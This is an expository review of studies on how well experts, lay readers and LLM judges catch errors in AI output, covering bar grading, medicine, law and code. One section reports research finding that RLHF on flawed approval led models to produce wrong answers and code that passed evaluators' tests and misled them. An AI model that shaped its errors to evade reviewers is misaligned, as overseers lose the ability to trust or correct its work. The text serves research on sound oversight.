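The official grading regulation scores an answer out of 10 on both whether its conclusion is right and how good its reasoning is. A right conclusion earns 0–1 with unusable reasoning, 5–6 with acceptable reasoning and 7–8 with good reasoning. Agreement among the examiners, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 over all 15 answers. It was 0.78 on the first question and 0.55 on the third, but −0.34, worse than chance, on the second.

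The second question concerned the authority of company directors, and one part asked whether a seller could demand payment for refrigerators from a company. The model answer relied on section 1023/1 of the code, an exception that protects people who act in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but argued from the general rule in section 1023 and never named the exception. The table shows the scores that the examiners and three LLM judges gave those three answers.

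| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three examiners accepted that the conclusions were right, but they disagreed about whether reasoning that omits the decisive provision is nearly worthless or still good. The regulation doesn't address this. A's stricter marking in general explains little of the gap on the three disputed answers, since A averaged 5.5 on the other twelve, compared with 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C. Excluding the three disputed answers raises the examiners' agreement (alpha) from 0.36 to 0.73.

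Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 26 LLM judges the same material as the examiners: the question, the regulation, the model answer and the candidate's answer. On the disputed answers, 18 of the LLMs averaged 6 or more, like B and C, and four averaged between 5 and 6. Three fell in the gap between the two readings. The last, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.3, close to A's average of 1.3, but its individual scores were 5.5, 1 and 0.5. No LLM consistently reproduced A's stricter reading. The LLMs in the table noticed the omission, and named section 1023/1 in every written explanation, but they put it in a milder category.

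Those three LLMs had an alpha of 0.77 over the 15 answers, about twice the examiners' figure. This mostly shows that the LLMs share one of two possible readings, not that they are better graders. Developers usually choose the LLM judge that agrees best with the examiners' average. Here that would hide the other reading, because the two lenient examiners outweigh the strict one, A, and a judge that graded like A would not be chosen.

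The study is very small, and the whole split rests on three answers to one question and on one dissenting examiner. The 95% confidence intervals for alpha overlap, running from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the three LLMs. Many of the 26 LLMs come from the same few developers, so they don't amount to 26 independent opinions. The researchers also chose not to let the examiners compare standards beforehand, and a short conversation might have closed the gap. The regulation's silence doesn't depend on the sample size, though. It would affect any candidate who left out a decisive provision, and that candidate could lose six or seven marks out of ten.

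### Comparisons of professional work

Bar examiners have a regulation to work from, but much professional work has no official standard. The simplest approach there is to ask experts which of two pieces of work they prefer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, did this for tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and finance. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by AI systems and by a human professional, and could declare a tie. They usually spent more than an hour on each comparison.

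Pairs of experts judging the same comparison agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Both figures give half credit when one rater declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct them for chance because they considered the usual statistics less suited to these ordered scores, although Krippendorff's alpha can handle such scores. A correction would lower both figures considerably. Experts who tossed a coin would agree half the time, so the corrected agreement between experts can be no higher than about 0.42.

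The one-coin model described earlier can be used to estimate accuracy from agreement, if we assume that every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and errors are independent. Agreement of 70.8% then implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time, and the automated grader about 74%. The five-point gap in agreement would therefore correspond to an eight-point gap in accuracy. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, which would make a panel well worth its cost.

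Those assumptions are generous, because many of the comparisons probably have no single right answer. The experts considered structure, style and layout as well as correctness, with no set rule for how much each should count. In these tests Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert who cares most about calculations and one who cares most about a clean slide deck could reasonably choose different winners, and adding a third expert would only show which preference is more common. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because systems have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

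Experts agreed most often when judging the weakest models, because they could easily tell those models' work from a professional's. The 71% agreement rate is therefore specific to the models of 2025. The same experts would probably agree less often on stronger models, whose work is harder to distinguish, even if their judgment were no worse.

### Noise, unclear criteria and differences of view

You can't tell from an agreement statistic why raters disagree, but the right remedy depends on the reason. If a rater would give a different verdict on another day, the disagreement is noise, and averaging more ratings reduces it. The direct way to measure noise is to have people judge some outputs twice, weeks apart. Neither the HealthBench physicians nor the Thai examiners did this, so it isn't clear how much of their disagreement is noise.

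An unclear criterion produces a different pattern, in which raters notice the same features of an output but consistently classify them differently, as the Thai examiners did. Resolving this requires writing the missing rule, for example that an answer without the decisive provision can earn at most 5, and adding more raters would not help.

Making the task more precise can improve agreement on some criteria but not others. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts first scored whole AI answers on a five-point scale. They then judged the answers again after a program had divided them into short units of information, so that everyone assessed the same pieces. Agreement on correctness improved by 11%. Agreement on relevance stayed low, probably because the experts still had to decide how relevant a point must be for a particular task. Training doesn't remove all disagreement either.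 In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts attended a session on the EU's AI Act before judging whether technical documents complied with it, and their alpha was only 0.651.

Sometimes raters understand the criterion, apply it consistently and still disagree, because they hold different views of what a good answer is. The best evidence comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people in distress. The psychiatrists used five-point scales with written descriptions of the levels and had practised together for 90 minutes, but their single-rater ICCs still ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities. They disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide, and least on responses about attention deficit disorder.

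The lowest ICC was for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response states the limits of a chatbot. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that Expert A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. Random error could not produce such a regular pattern. In interviews, C explained that a high mark required the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

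Jafari and colleagues conclude that differences like this are matters of clinical philosophy that better measurement can't resolve. The evidence for that is suggestive but thin. Each philosophy in the study belongs to one person, and the psychiatrists were interviewed after they gave their ratings, so they may have been rationalising their scores. A sentence in the rubric stating whether an explicit disclaimer was necessary would also probably have removed most of the disagreement about boundaries.

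But it would have done so by adopting C's standard or A's, and the psychiatrists might still have disagreed about which is better for patients. How raters respond to a clarified rubric therefore helps show whether they disagreed because the rubric was unclear or because their views really differ. The wording was the problem if they accept the new rule as what they meant all along, but if some follow it under protest, they still disagree about the standard even though their scores now match.

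Averaging is a poor way to handle such a dispute. The mean of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard, and a developer who trained a chatbot on such averages would be aiming for a policy that no expert had recommended. German examination law offers a better model. Nagl explains that examiners may set their own standards if they apply them equally to every script, but must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because they would have decided differently. Reviewers of AI output could likewise reserve "wrong" for answers that no competent colleague would defend, and record other objections separately. This works for grades and benchmarks, but whoever is responsible for a crisis chatbot still has to choose whether it tells every user that it is an AI, and a larger panel would only measure the split among psychiatrists more precisely.

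## Specialists and non-specialists tested on the same answers

Experts who disagree about standards may still see errors that other people miss. Researchers can test this by giving specialists and non-specialists the same material, preferably with errors the researchers already know about.

### Answering a question and judging an answer

GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Its designers wanted questions that a web search would not solve, so they tested each one on specialists and non-specialists. One of the designers describes the process in a post on an NYU website. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist answered it and commented on it. The writer could then revise it once before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled non-specialists also tried each question, with free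 use of the web. They spent over 35 minutes on each and could earn large bonuses for right answers.

Specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. They admitted a mistake in a quarter of the mismatches, and counting those as agreement raises the figure to 74%. Non-specialists scored 34% after half an hour of searching, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), and guessing would give 25%. Someone who knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest scores $k + (1-k)/4$, so 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers and 65% to knowing 53%.

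Most published model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the specialists got right (allowing for obvious slips) and most non-specialists got wrong. That selection guarantees a gap between the two groups, so the full set is a better guide to what expertise adds. Models have since overtaken both groups. The best model scored 39% in 2023, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says models crossed the expert range roughly a year later. The results page of UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 92.9% on Diamond in December 2025 and human experts at 69.7%. The tracking site LabIndex gives a higher expert score, 81.3%, but lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.1% in June 2026.

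GPQA tested people on answering questions, not on reviewing answers, but its scores can be used to estimate what would happen if reviewers answered each question themselves and flagged any model answer that differed from theirs. This example assumes a model that gets 93% of 1,000 questions right, and reviewers whose errors are independent of the model's and spread evenly over the wrong options. A specialist who is right 70% of the time would flag 63 of the 70 wrong answers and 279 of the 930 right ones. A non-specialist who is right 34% of the time would flag 55 of the wrong answers and 614 of the right ones. Expertise would mainly reduce false alarms, but about four in five of the specialist's flags would still be mistaken.

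In practice, reviewers also read the model's reasoning, which can make checking easier than solving or lead them to accept a mistake they would never have made themselves. Specialists can be poor checkers too. For *DeepFact* (2026), researchers with PhD-level training judged claims from AI-written reports in areas where they had published. They picked the reports they felt most confident about and knew their pay depended on hidden tests, yet they were right on only 60.8% of the test claims. The sampling favoured important and risky claims, so their accuracy on ordinary output might be higher.

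Expertise is also narrow. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists averaged 73.3% on 600 chemistry questions, but one of them scored 94.1% in his own subfield. A chemist may therefore be a much weaker rater of work from another subfield than the job title suggests. The eight did better as a group, with at least five choosing the reference answer on 94.0% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, with the same average accuracy, that would have happened on only about 86%. Their errors therefore overlapped less than chance would predict, presumably because their gaps in knowledge lay in different subfields.

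### Three physicians and 70 drug questions

Krichevsky and colleagues compared how people with different levels of training judged answers to 70 questions sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School in 2023. Nearly all the questions concerned individual patients, and more than half involved drug interactions. The centre's staff had answered them with a senior physician's approval, and the researchers also put them to ChatGPT 3.5.

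Three physicians then read both unlabeled answers to every question. The "beginner" was a resident in internal medicine and clinical toxicology with one year of experience, the "advanced" evaluator was a resident in internal medicine with four years, and the "expert" was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years. Only the expert was a specialist in the subject of these answers.

| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert | Krippendorff's alpha |
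|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 69 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 0.943 |
| Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer | 32 (45.7%) | 23 (32.9%) | 39 (55.7%) | 0.486, for both sources |
| Found a factual error in the physicians' answer | 4 (5.7%) | 5 (7.1%) | 12 (17.1%) | |
| Median quality of information, chatbot / physicians | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 0.789 |
| Median quality of language, chatbot / physicians | 4 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 4 | −0.160 |

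One year of experience was enough to tell which answer was better, because ChatGPT 3.5's answers were so much worse than the physicians'. That probably wouldn't hold for current models. Finding the errors was harder. If all 39 chatbot answers the expert flagged did contain errors, the beginner caught at most 32 of them (82%) and the advanced evaluator at most 23 (59%). They caught fewer if some of their flags were on answers the expert hadn't flagged. The study had no answer key for errors, so some of the expert's extra flags may be false alarms.

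Experience might matter because some errors are harder to notice than others. Most doctors would notice that ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The worst faults in the physicians' answers were omissions, such as failing to mention that moxonidine, a blood pressure drug, could be causing a patient's depression. Only a reader who already knows about that side effect would notice the omission. The evaluators sometimes counted omissions as errors, which may be why the expert flagged so many of the physicians' answers.

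Krichevsky and colleagues conclude that detection rates reflected the evaluators' expertise. The study had only one evaluator at each level, so it can't separate expertise from personal strictness. The advanced evaluator flagged fewer answers than the beginner despite three more years of practice, perhaps because the beginner was also training in toxicology, which is closer to the subject. The expert gave the lowest marks for language to both sources, so the expert's extra error flags could partly reflect strictness. Separating the two would require several evaluators at each level, because similarly qualified people can disagree widely, as the psychiatrists did over chatbot disclaimers.

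The evaluators also knew more than they were meant to. They recognised the chatbot's text in at least 98.6% of cases, and all three had co-written the study. Some of their agreement about errors reflects a general difference between the two sources. If they had flagged answers from each source at random, at the rates in the table, their alpha would still have been about 0.14.

### Factual errors in scientific definitions

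People with some training in the subject agreed more with each other about errors when Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, repeated a 2022 evaluation. In the original, two raters checked 300 AI-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. For the repeat, two psychology PhD students checked the same definitions, searching the web when unsure. Two medical students then rated the medical definitions, and a physics student and a PhD-level physicist rated the physics definitions.

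| Raters | Definitions | Both found an error | Gave the same verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology PhD students | 300 | 54.0% | 76.0% | 0.466 |
| Medical students | 174 | 58.6% | 85.6% | 0.682 |
| Physics student and physicist | 42 | 92.9% | 97.6% | 0.790 |

Florescu and colleagues conclude that only experts in the relevant field should evaluate such definitions. Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The pairs rated different sets of definitions, so a fair comparison would need the psychology students' agreement on the medical and physics definitions alone. The physics pair agreed that 39 definitions contained an error and two did not, and disagreed on one. A second disagreement would have lowered their alpha from 0.79 to 0.65 or lower.

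There was no reference answer here either, so it is unclear whether the physics pair rejected nearly everything because they saw real errors or because they treated incomplete definitions as wrong. One medical rater explained that medical information should be "complete, very clear and precise". Training helped less when raters scored how serious an error was, with an alpha of 0.507 in medicine and 0.369 in physics, compared with 0.132 for the psychology students.

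The original study's ranking of the three systems that wrote the definitions also disappeared when the raters changed. The original raters, who included some of that study's authors, had both found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions. The psychology students' figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. Soni and Demner-Fushman's ranking of 28 systems held with one medical student as rater instead of three, but those students had similar training. A ranking may be much less stable when the kind of rater changes.

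### Lay readers and inaccurate medical advice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 lay readers whether chatbot advice about five common health problems was accurate. Of the 15 answers, 10 were accurate and 5 inaccurate. Across the pooled responses, the catch rate was 58% and the false-alarm rate was 14%. When the advice was inaccurate, readers accepted it in 23% of their judgments and were neutral in 19%.

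Those averages combine topics with very different results. For heartburn, 76.5% of readers rejected the inaccurate advice, compared with 41.7% for chest pain, where a delay could be fatal. The readers had no help, and an AI critic or a debate between two models might raise these figures. A larger uncertainty is that Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves, and no clinician checked the labels. No specialists judged the same answers, so the study measures lay performance but not the gap between lay readers and specialists.

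In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded 150 AI answers to questions from a telemedicine site for accuracy. The researchers then selected 30 with high accuracy and 30 with low accuracy, and added 30 answers by the site's doctors. Lay readers who did not know the sources rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow the advice.

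Accuracy made some difference to the readers, who rated only the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors'. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may also have been acceptable, because the category included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe". But a fluent answer clearly didn't have to be accurate for lay readers to approve of it. A separate group found the low-accuracy answers just as easy to follow, rating their understanding of them at 4.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.53 for the high-accuracy ones.

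### Code and legal advice

A non-specialist judging AI-written code may never see the code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of eight AI data analyses, after making sure that the explanations matched the code. They warned participants in every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered the best performers a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

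Participants detected no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They did better on flaws they could see from the request itself. Five of the ten noticed that the AI had tried only $1,000 when asked to test prices between $800 and $1,200. But most did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks left out seasonal effects. Seasonality is basic marketing knowledge, which they had but failed to apply inside an unfamiliar technical method. Data scientists might have missed some of these flaws too, but Virk and Liu did not test them on the same explanations.

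In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers at different levels repaired faulty programs, some with help from GPT-4o mini, and a proof tool determined whether each repair met its specification. Expert programmers could often recognise and ignore the model's false answers, while novices were at serious risk of following them. The sample was small, and participants produced repairs rather than rating them. A similar pattern appears in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), where people with one year of programming experience rated AI explanations of bugs higher on all five criteria than people with three years. The study did not check whether the ratings were deserved, so it shows only that the more experienced group was stricter.

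People can know that AI code may be wrong and still fail to find the errors. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals, who held broadly similar views of the code's quality. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked it, and the only respondents who said they never did were non-developers.

The evidence in law is thinner. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) describes three experiments with 288 lay people. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on an LLM's advice than on a lawyer's. The researchers suggest in Stuff, a news site, that the LLM's more complex language may be one reason. No lawyers rated the advice, and the researchers did not measure whether it was correct, so the preference could have been justified.

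A small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026) gives an indirect reason to doubt lay judgment of legal answers. Sixteen undergraduates read real civil cases for two minutes each, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important to the dispute, and the other students included 68.1%. People who don't know which facts matter will probably also struggle to notice when an AI answer doesn't account for one.

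### Clarity, helpfulness and the choice of criteria

Non-specialists are better judges of some qualities. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini's summaries of the notes of 50 children in cardiac intensive care. Two cardiologists and two parents of other heart patients read each summary alongside the original notes. The parents' average scores on three questions about helpfulness ranged from 3.25 to 3.36 out of 4. The cardiologists' average was 2.97 when they were asked how helpful a summary would be to a patient's family.

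The cardiologists were guessing at other people's needs, so the parents' ratings should count for more on this question. But the parents rated only readability and helpfulness, while the cardiologists also rated the summaries 3.19 for accuracy, 3.04 for completeness and 2.96 for how little revision they needed. A parent could find a summary very helpful without knowing that it left out something important.

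Non-specialists can therefore be trusted to judge whether an answer is clear to them, whether its layout helps and whether they could carry out its steps. They can also catch some contradictions between an answer and the request. Their approval is weak evidence that the facts are right, and even weaker evidence that nothing important is missing. A clarity rating measures whether readers feel they understand, so a few questions about the content would better test whether they do.

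The same division appears when people write the criteria themselves. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs to write criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three AI answers. Five LLMs did the same.

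The specialists wrote criteria that went beyond the prompt. One dietitian required a recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. Lay users asked for plain language, clear headings and affordable food. The LLMs mostly restated the prompt, for instance by requiring advice "tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease". Dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria each on diet safety before seeing the answers and 2.0 afterwards, while lay users wrote none at either stage.

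People changed their criteria after reading the answers. The dietitians had written no criteria about visual formatting beforehand but averaged 1.4 afterwards. Both groups of people added criteria when they noticed gaps or errors, while the LLMs tended to add criteria for features the answers already contained. An LLM that writes its rubric after reading a flawed answer could therefore make the flaw a criterion. Human and LLM criteria sometimes conflicted directly. One LLM's criterion required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

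Szymanski and colleagues recommend that specialists write criteria before anyone sees the output, and that lay users give input on usability. They did not test whether these criteria make verdicts more accurate, and a single specialist's criterion can be disputable. But a precise criterion could let other raters apply some specialist knowledge. For example, a lay rater who doesn't know how much added sugar is too much can check a cereal label against a 20% limit.

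## Experiments on what misleads reviewers

Reviewers who know enough to spot an error can still approve it. To find out why, experimenters have varied how visible an error is, how developers trained the model, what reviewers see before they judge, and who they think produced the work. The evidence on hidden errors comes mainly from code. Studies of AI suggestions and labels mostly used school marks, teaching videos and quotes from community discussions, so applying their results to medicine, law or code takes some extrapolation.

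### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to write small functions with an AI coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent delivered one correct function, one with a defect that an automatic check caught, and one with a "silent" defect that the check missed. The researchers explained in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

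Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for defects they didn't, so asking reviewers how confident they are would do little to show which code needs a second review.

The results varied greatly by defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed this. In a scheduling task, the code merged back-to-back classes into one because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only 1 of 12 participants fixed that, although the group's average confidence was 4.08. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

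Nearly everyone did some checking of their own. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest drop-off was between tasks where participants checked the code at all and tasks where they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. These checks could miss the billing defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should come to zero. More generic checks would probably not have helped, but a list of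 requirements with one test for each might have.

More skilled programmers seemed better at fixing the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

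After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but their checks were better targeted. This suggests that feedback on missed errors helps, but everyone received it, so practice might explain the improvement equally well.

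A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the evidence that the effect fades is tentative. People may also be more careful in real work than in a short laboratory task, as one participant said.

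### Models trained on approval

Developers choose the defects in an experiment like this, but a model's training also affects what kinds of error it makes. The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a "reward model" predicts how raters would judge an output and that prediction sets the reward. If raters approve some wrong outputs, RLHF rewards those too.

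In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch, using small models of the time. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was right, after reading a model's choice and its argument for it. In another, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

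| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF.

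The training reward explains the programming result. Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model produced wrong programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, which suggests they didn't put in less effort.

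Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this may be due to faults in the training setup. In the question-answering task, the reward model never received the text that the questions were about. The language model received only a short opening extract, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer, so it could only learn to sound correct.

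When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld part of the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone did not explain the original result. The original paper's first author replied that the judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

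The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators still approved more wrong outputs from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found missing text in the programming task, where about 30% of problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, but they did not rerun that task. The programming task is the most relevant to technical review, and its central result hardly depends on the disputed setup, because a model rewarded for passing a few easy tests may well learn to pass them without solving the problem.

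The faulty setup also resembles some real ones, in which a rater judges a medical answer without the patient's record, or a legal answer without the contract, and so can reward only what sounds right.

### Whether training leaves the errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute turn this concern into a general argument. They examine a plan to have AI agents do the research on making later AI systems safe. Some of that research has no clear criteria for success, and people judge it with systematic flaws. Training agents on those judgments discourages the mistakes people notice but not the ones they overlook, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

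The earlier example of two correlated reviewers shows roughly how large this effect could be. It had 50 obvious errors, each with a 95% chance of being caught, and 50 subtle ones, each with a 25% chance. Suppose training removes every error that one rater catches. About 2.5 obvious errors and 37.5 subtle ones remain. A second reviewer with the same abilities would catch only 29% of these, compared with 60% of the original hundred, but about 28 errors would get past this reviewer, compared with 40 before training. Selection therefore makes reviewers look worse while reducing the number of errors that reach users. That number could rise only if training also disguised existing errors or created new ones that reviewers miss.

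In Wen and colleagues' study, training seems to have disguised errors rather than just removed the obvious ones. They calculated catch rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the wrong answer stayed the same and only the argument for it changed. The removal of obvious errors therefore can't explain the fall in catch rates. Models that they trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often when wrong. This supports the idea that training on flawed approval was the cause, although the question-answering evidence comes from the setup that Chandna and colleagues criticise.

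The corrected experiment doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues either. Training on complete information cut the share of wrong answers from 51% to 28%, but nobody tested whether people find the remaining errors harder to catch. The argument implies that they would, at least where the raters' judgment is systematically flawed. It is weaker where developers can train on correctness itself, for example with thorough software tests. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are relatively easy to catch.

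Reviewers' catch rates may therefore differ from one model to the next. A hospital or software team that tested its reviewers on an old model's errors would need to retest them after an update, even if the new model makes fewer errors overall.

### Suggestions that reviewers see first

People who see a plausible answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) by having 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by an AI model, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

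The suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though workers who saw suggestions also had to rate them. Those workers were more confident in their answers, and their labels overlapped more with the AI's. They rated the suggestions as about equally helpful whether or not the screen named AI as the source.

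Showing reviewers a model's suggestions can shift the reference answers used to score that model. Schroeder and colleagues found that a model scored significantly higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions than against labels from people who had worked alone. The same could happen if physicians wrote the reference answers for a medical benchmark by editing a chatbot's drafts.

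But the experiment can't show that suggestions made people less accurate, because many of the quotes had several defensible labels. Where there is a right answer, a good suggestion could help people find it. The crowdworkers were also not specialists, and someone who knows the subject well may have a firmer view to compare with the AI's.

People can also give AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded less to AI predictions than they should have, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The two results are consistent if a suggestion matters most to people who have not yet worked out their own answer. For secondary review, the loss of effort may be the bigger problem, because a reviewer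 who skips the work when the AI's prediction is confident will miss its confident mistakes.

For extracting information from historical French documents, *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) proposes showing reviewers two conflicting AI outputs instead of one suggestion to accept or reject, so that they have no single answer to anchor on. That seems plausible when the two systems disagree, but if both make the same mistake, the reviewer sees no conflict.

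### Planted errors in an AI judge's scores

Another remedy is to have reviewers judge the work before they see the AI's view. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel*, using teaching videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, on a five-point scale. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

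The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, and they gave the same low ratings to 10% of correct AI scores. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They were somewhat better at catching undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

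At those rates, if only 5% of the AI judge's scores were wrong, fewer than one in five of the experts' objections would point to a real error, which would make the objections hard to use. Natural errors may also be harder to catch than the planted ones, because Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video and on which the experts' consensus was clear.

The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% of cases where it was correct. Dong and colleagues describe this as noticing problems without necessarily revising. Leaving a score unchanged wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the experts had already scored each video on their own, and an expert whose score was sound was right to keep it when the AI's was wrong. The study gave experts no way to reject the AI's score and stop anyone from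 using it, so we don't know whether they would have.

*Looks Fine to Me* gives a clearer example of people noticing a defect but not acting on it effectively. In 4 of the 30 cases where participants recognised a silent defect through a targeted check, they still handed over faulty code. In another 5 cases, they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it.

Reluctance to revise does more harm when the AI is right and the expert is wrong. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error, but an expert who kept their first score would still have been wrong.

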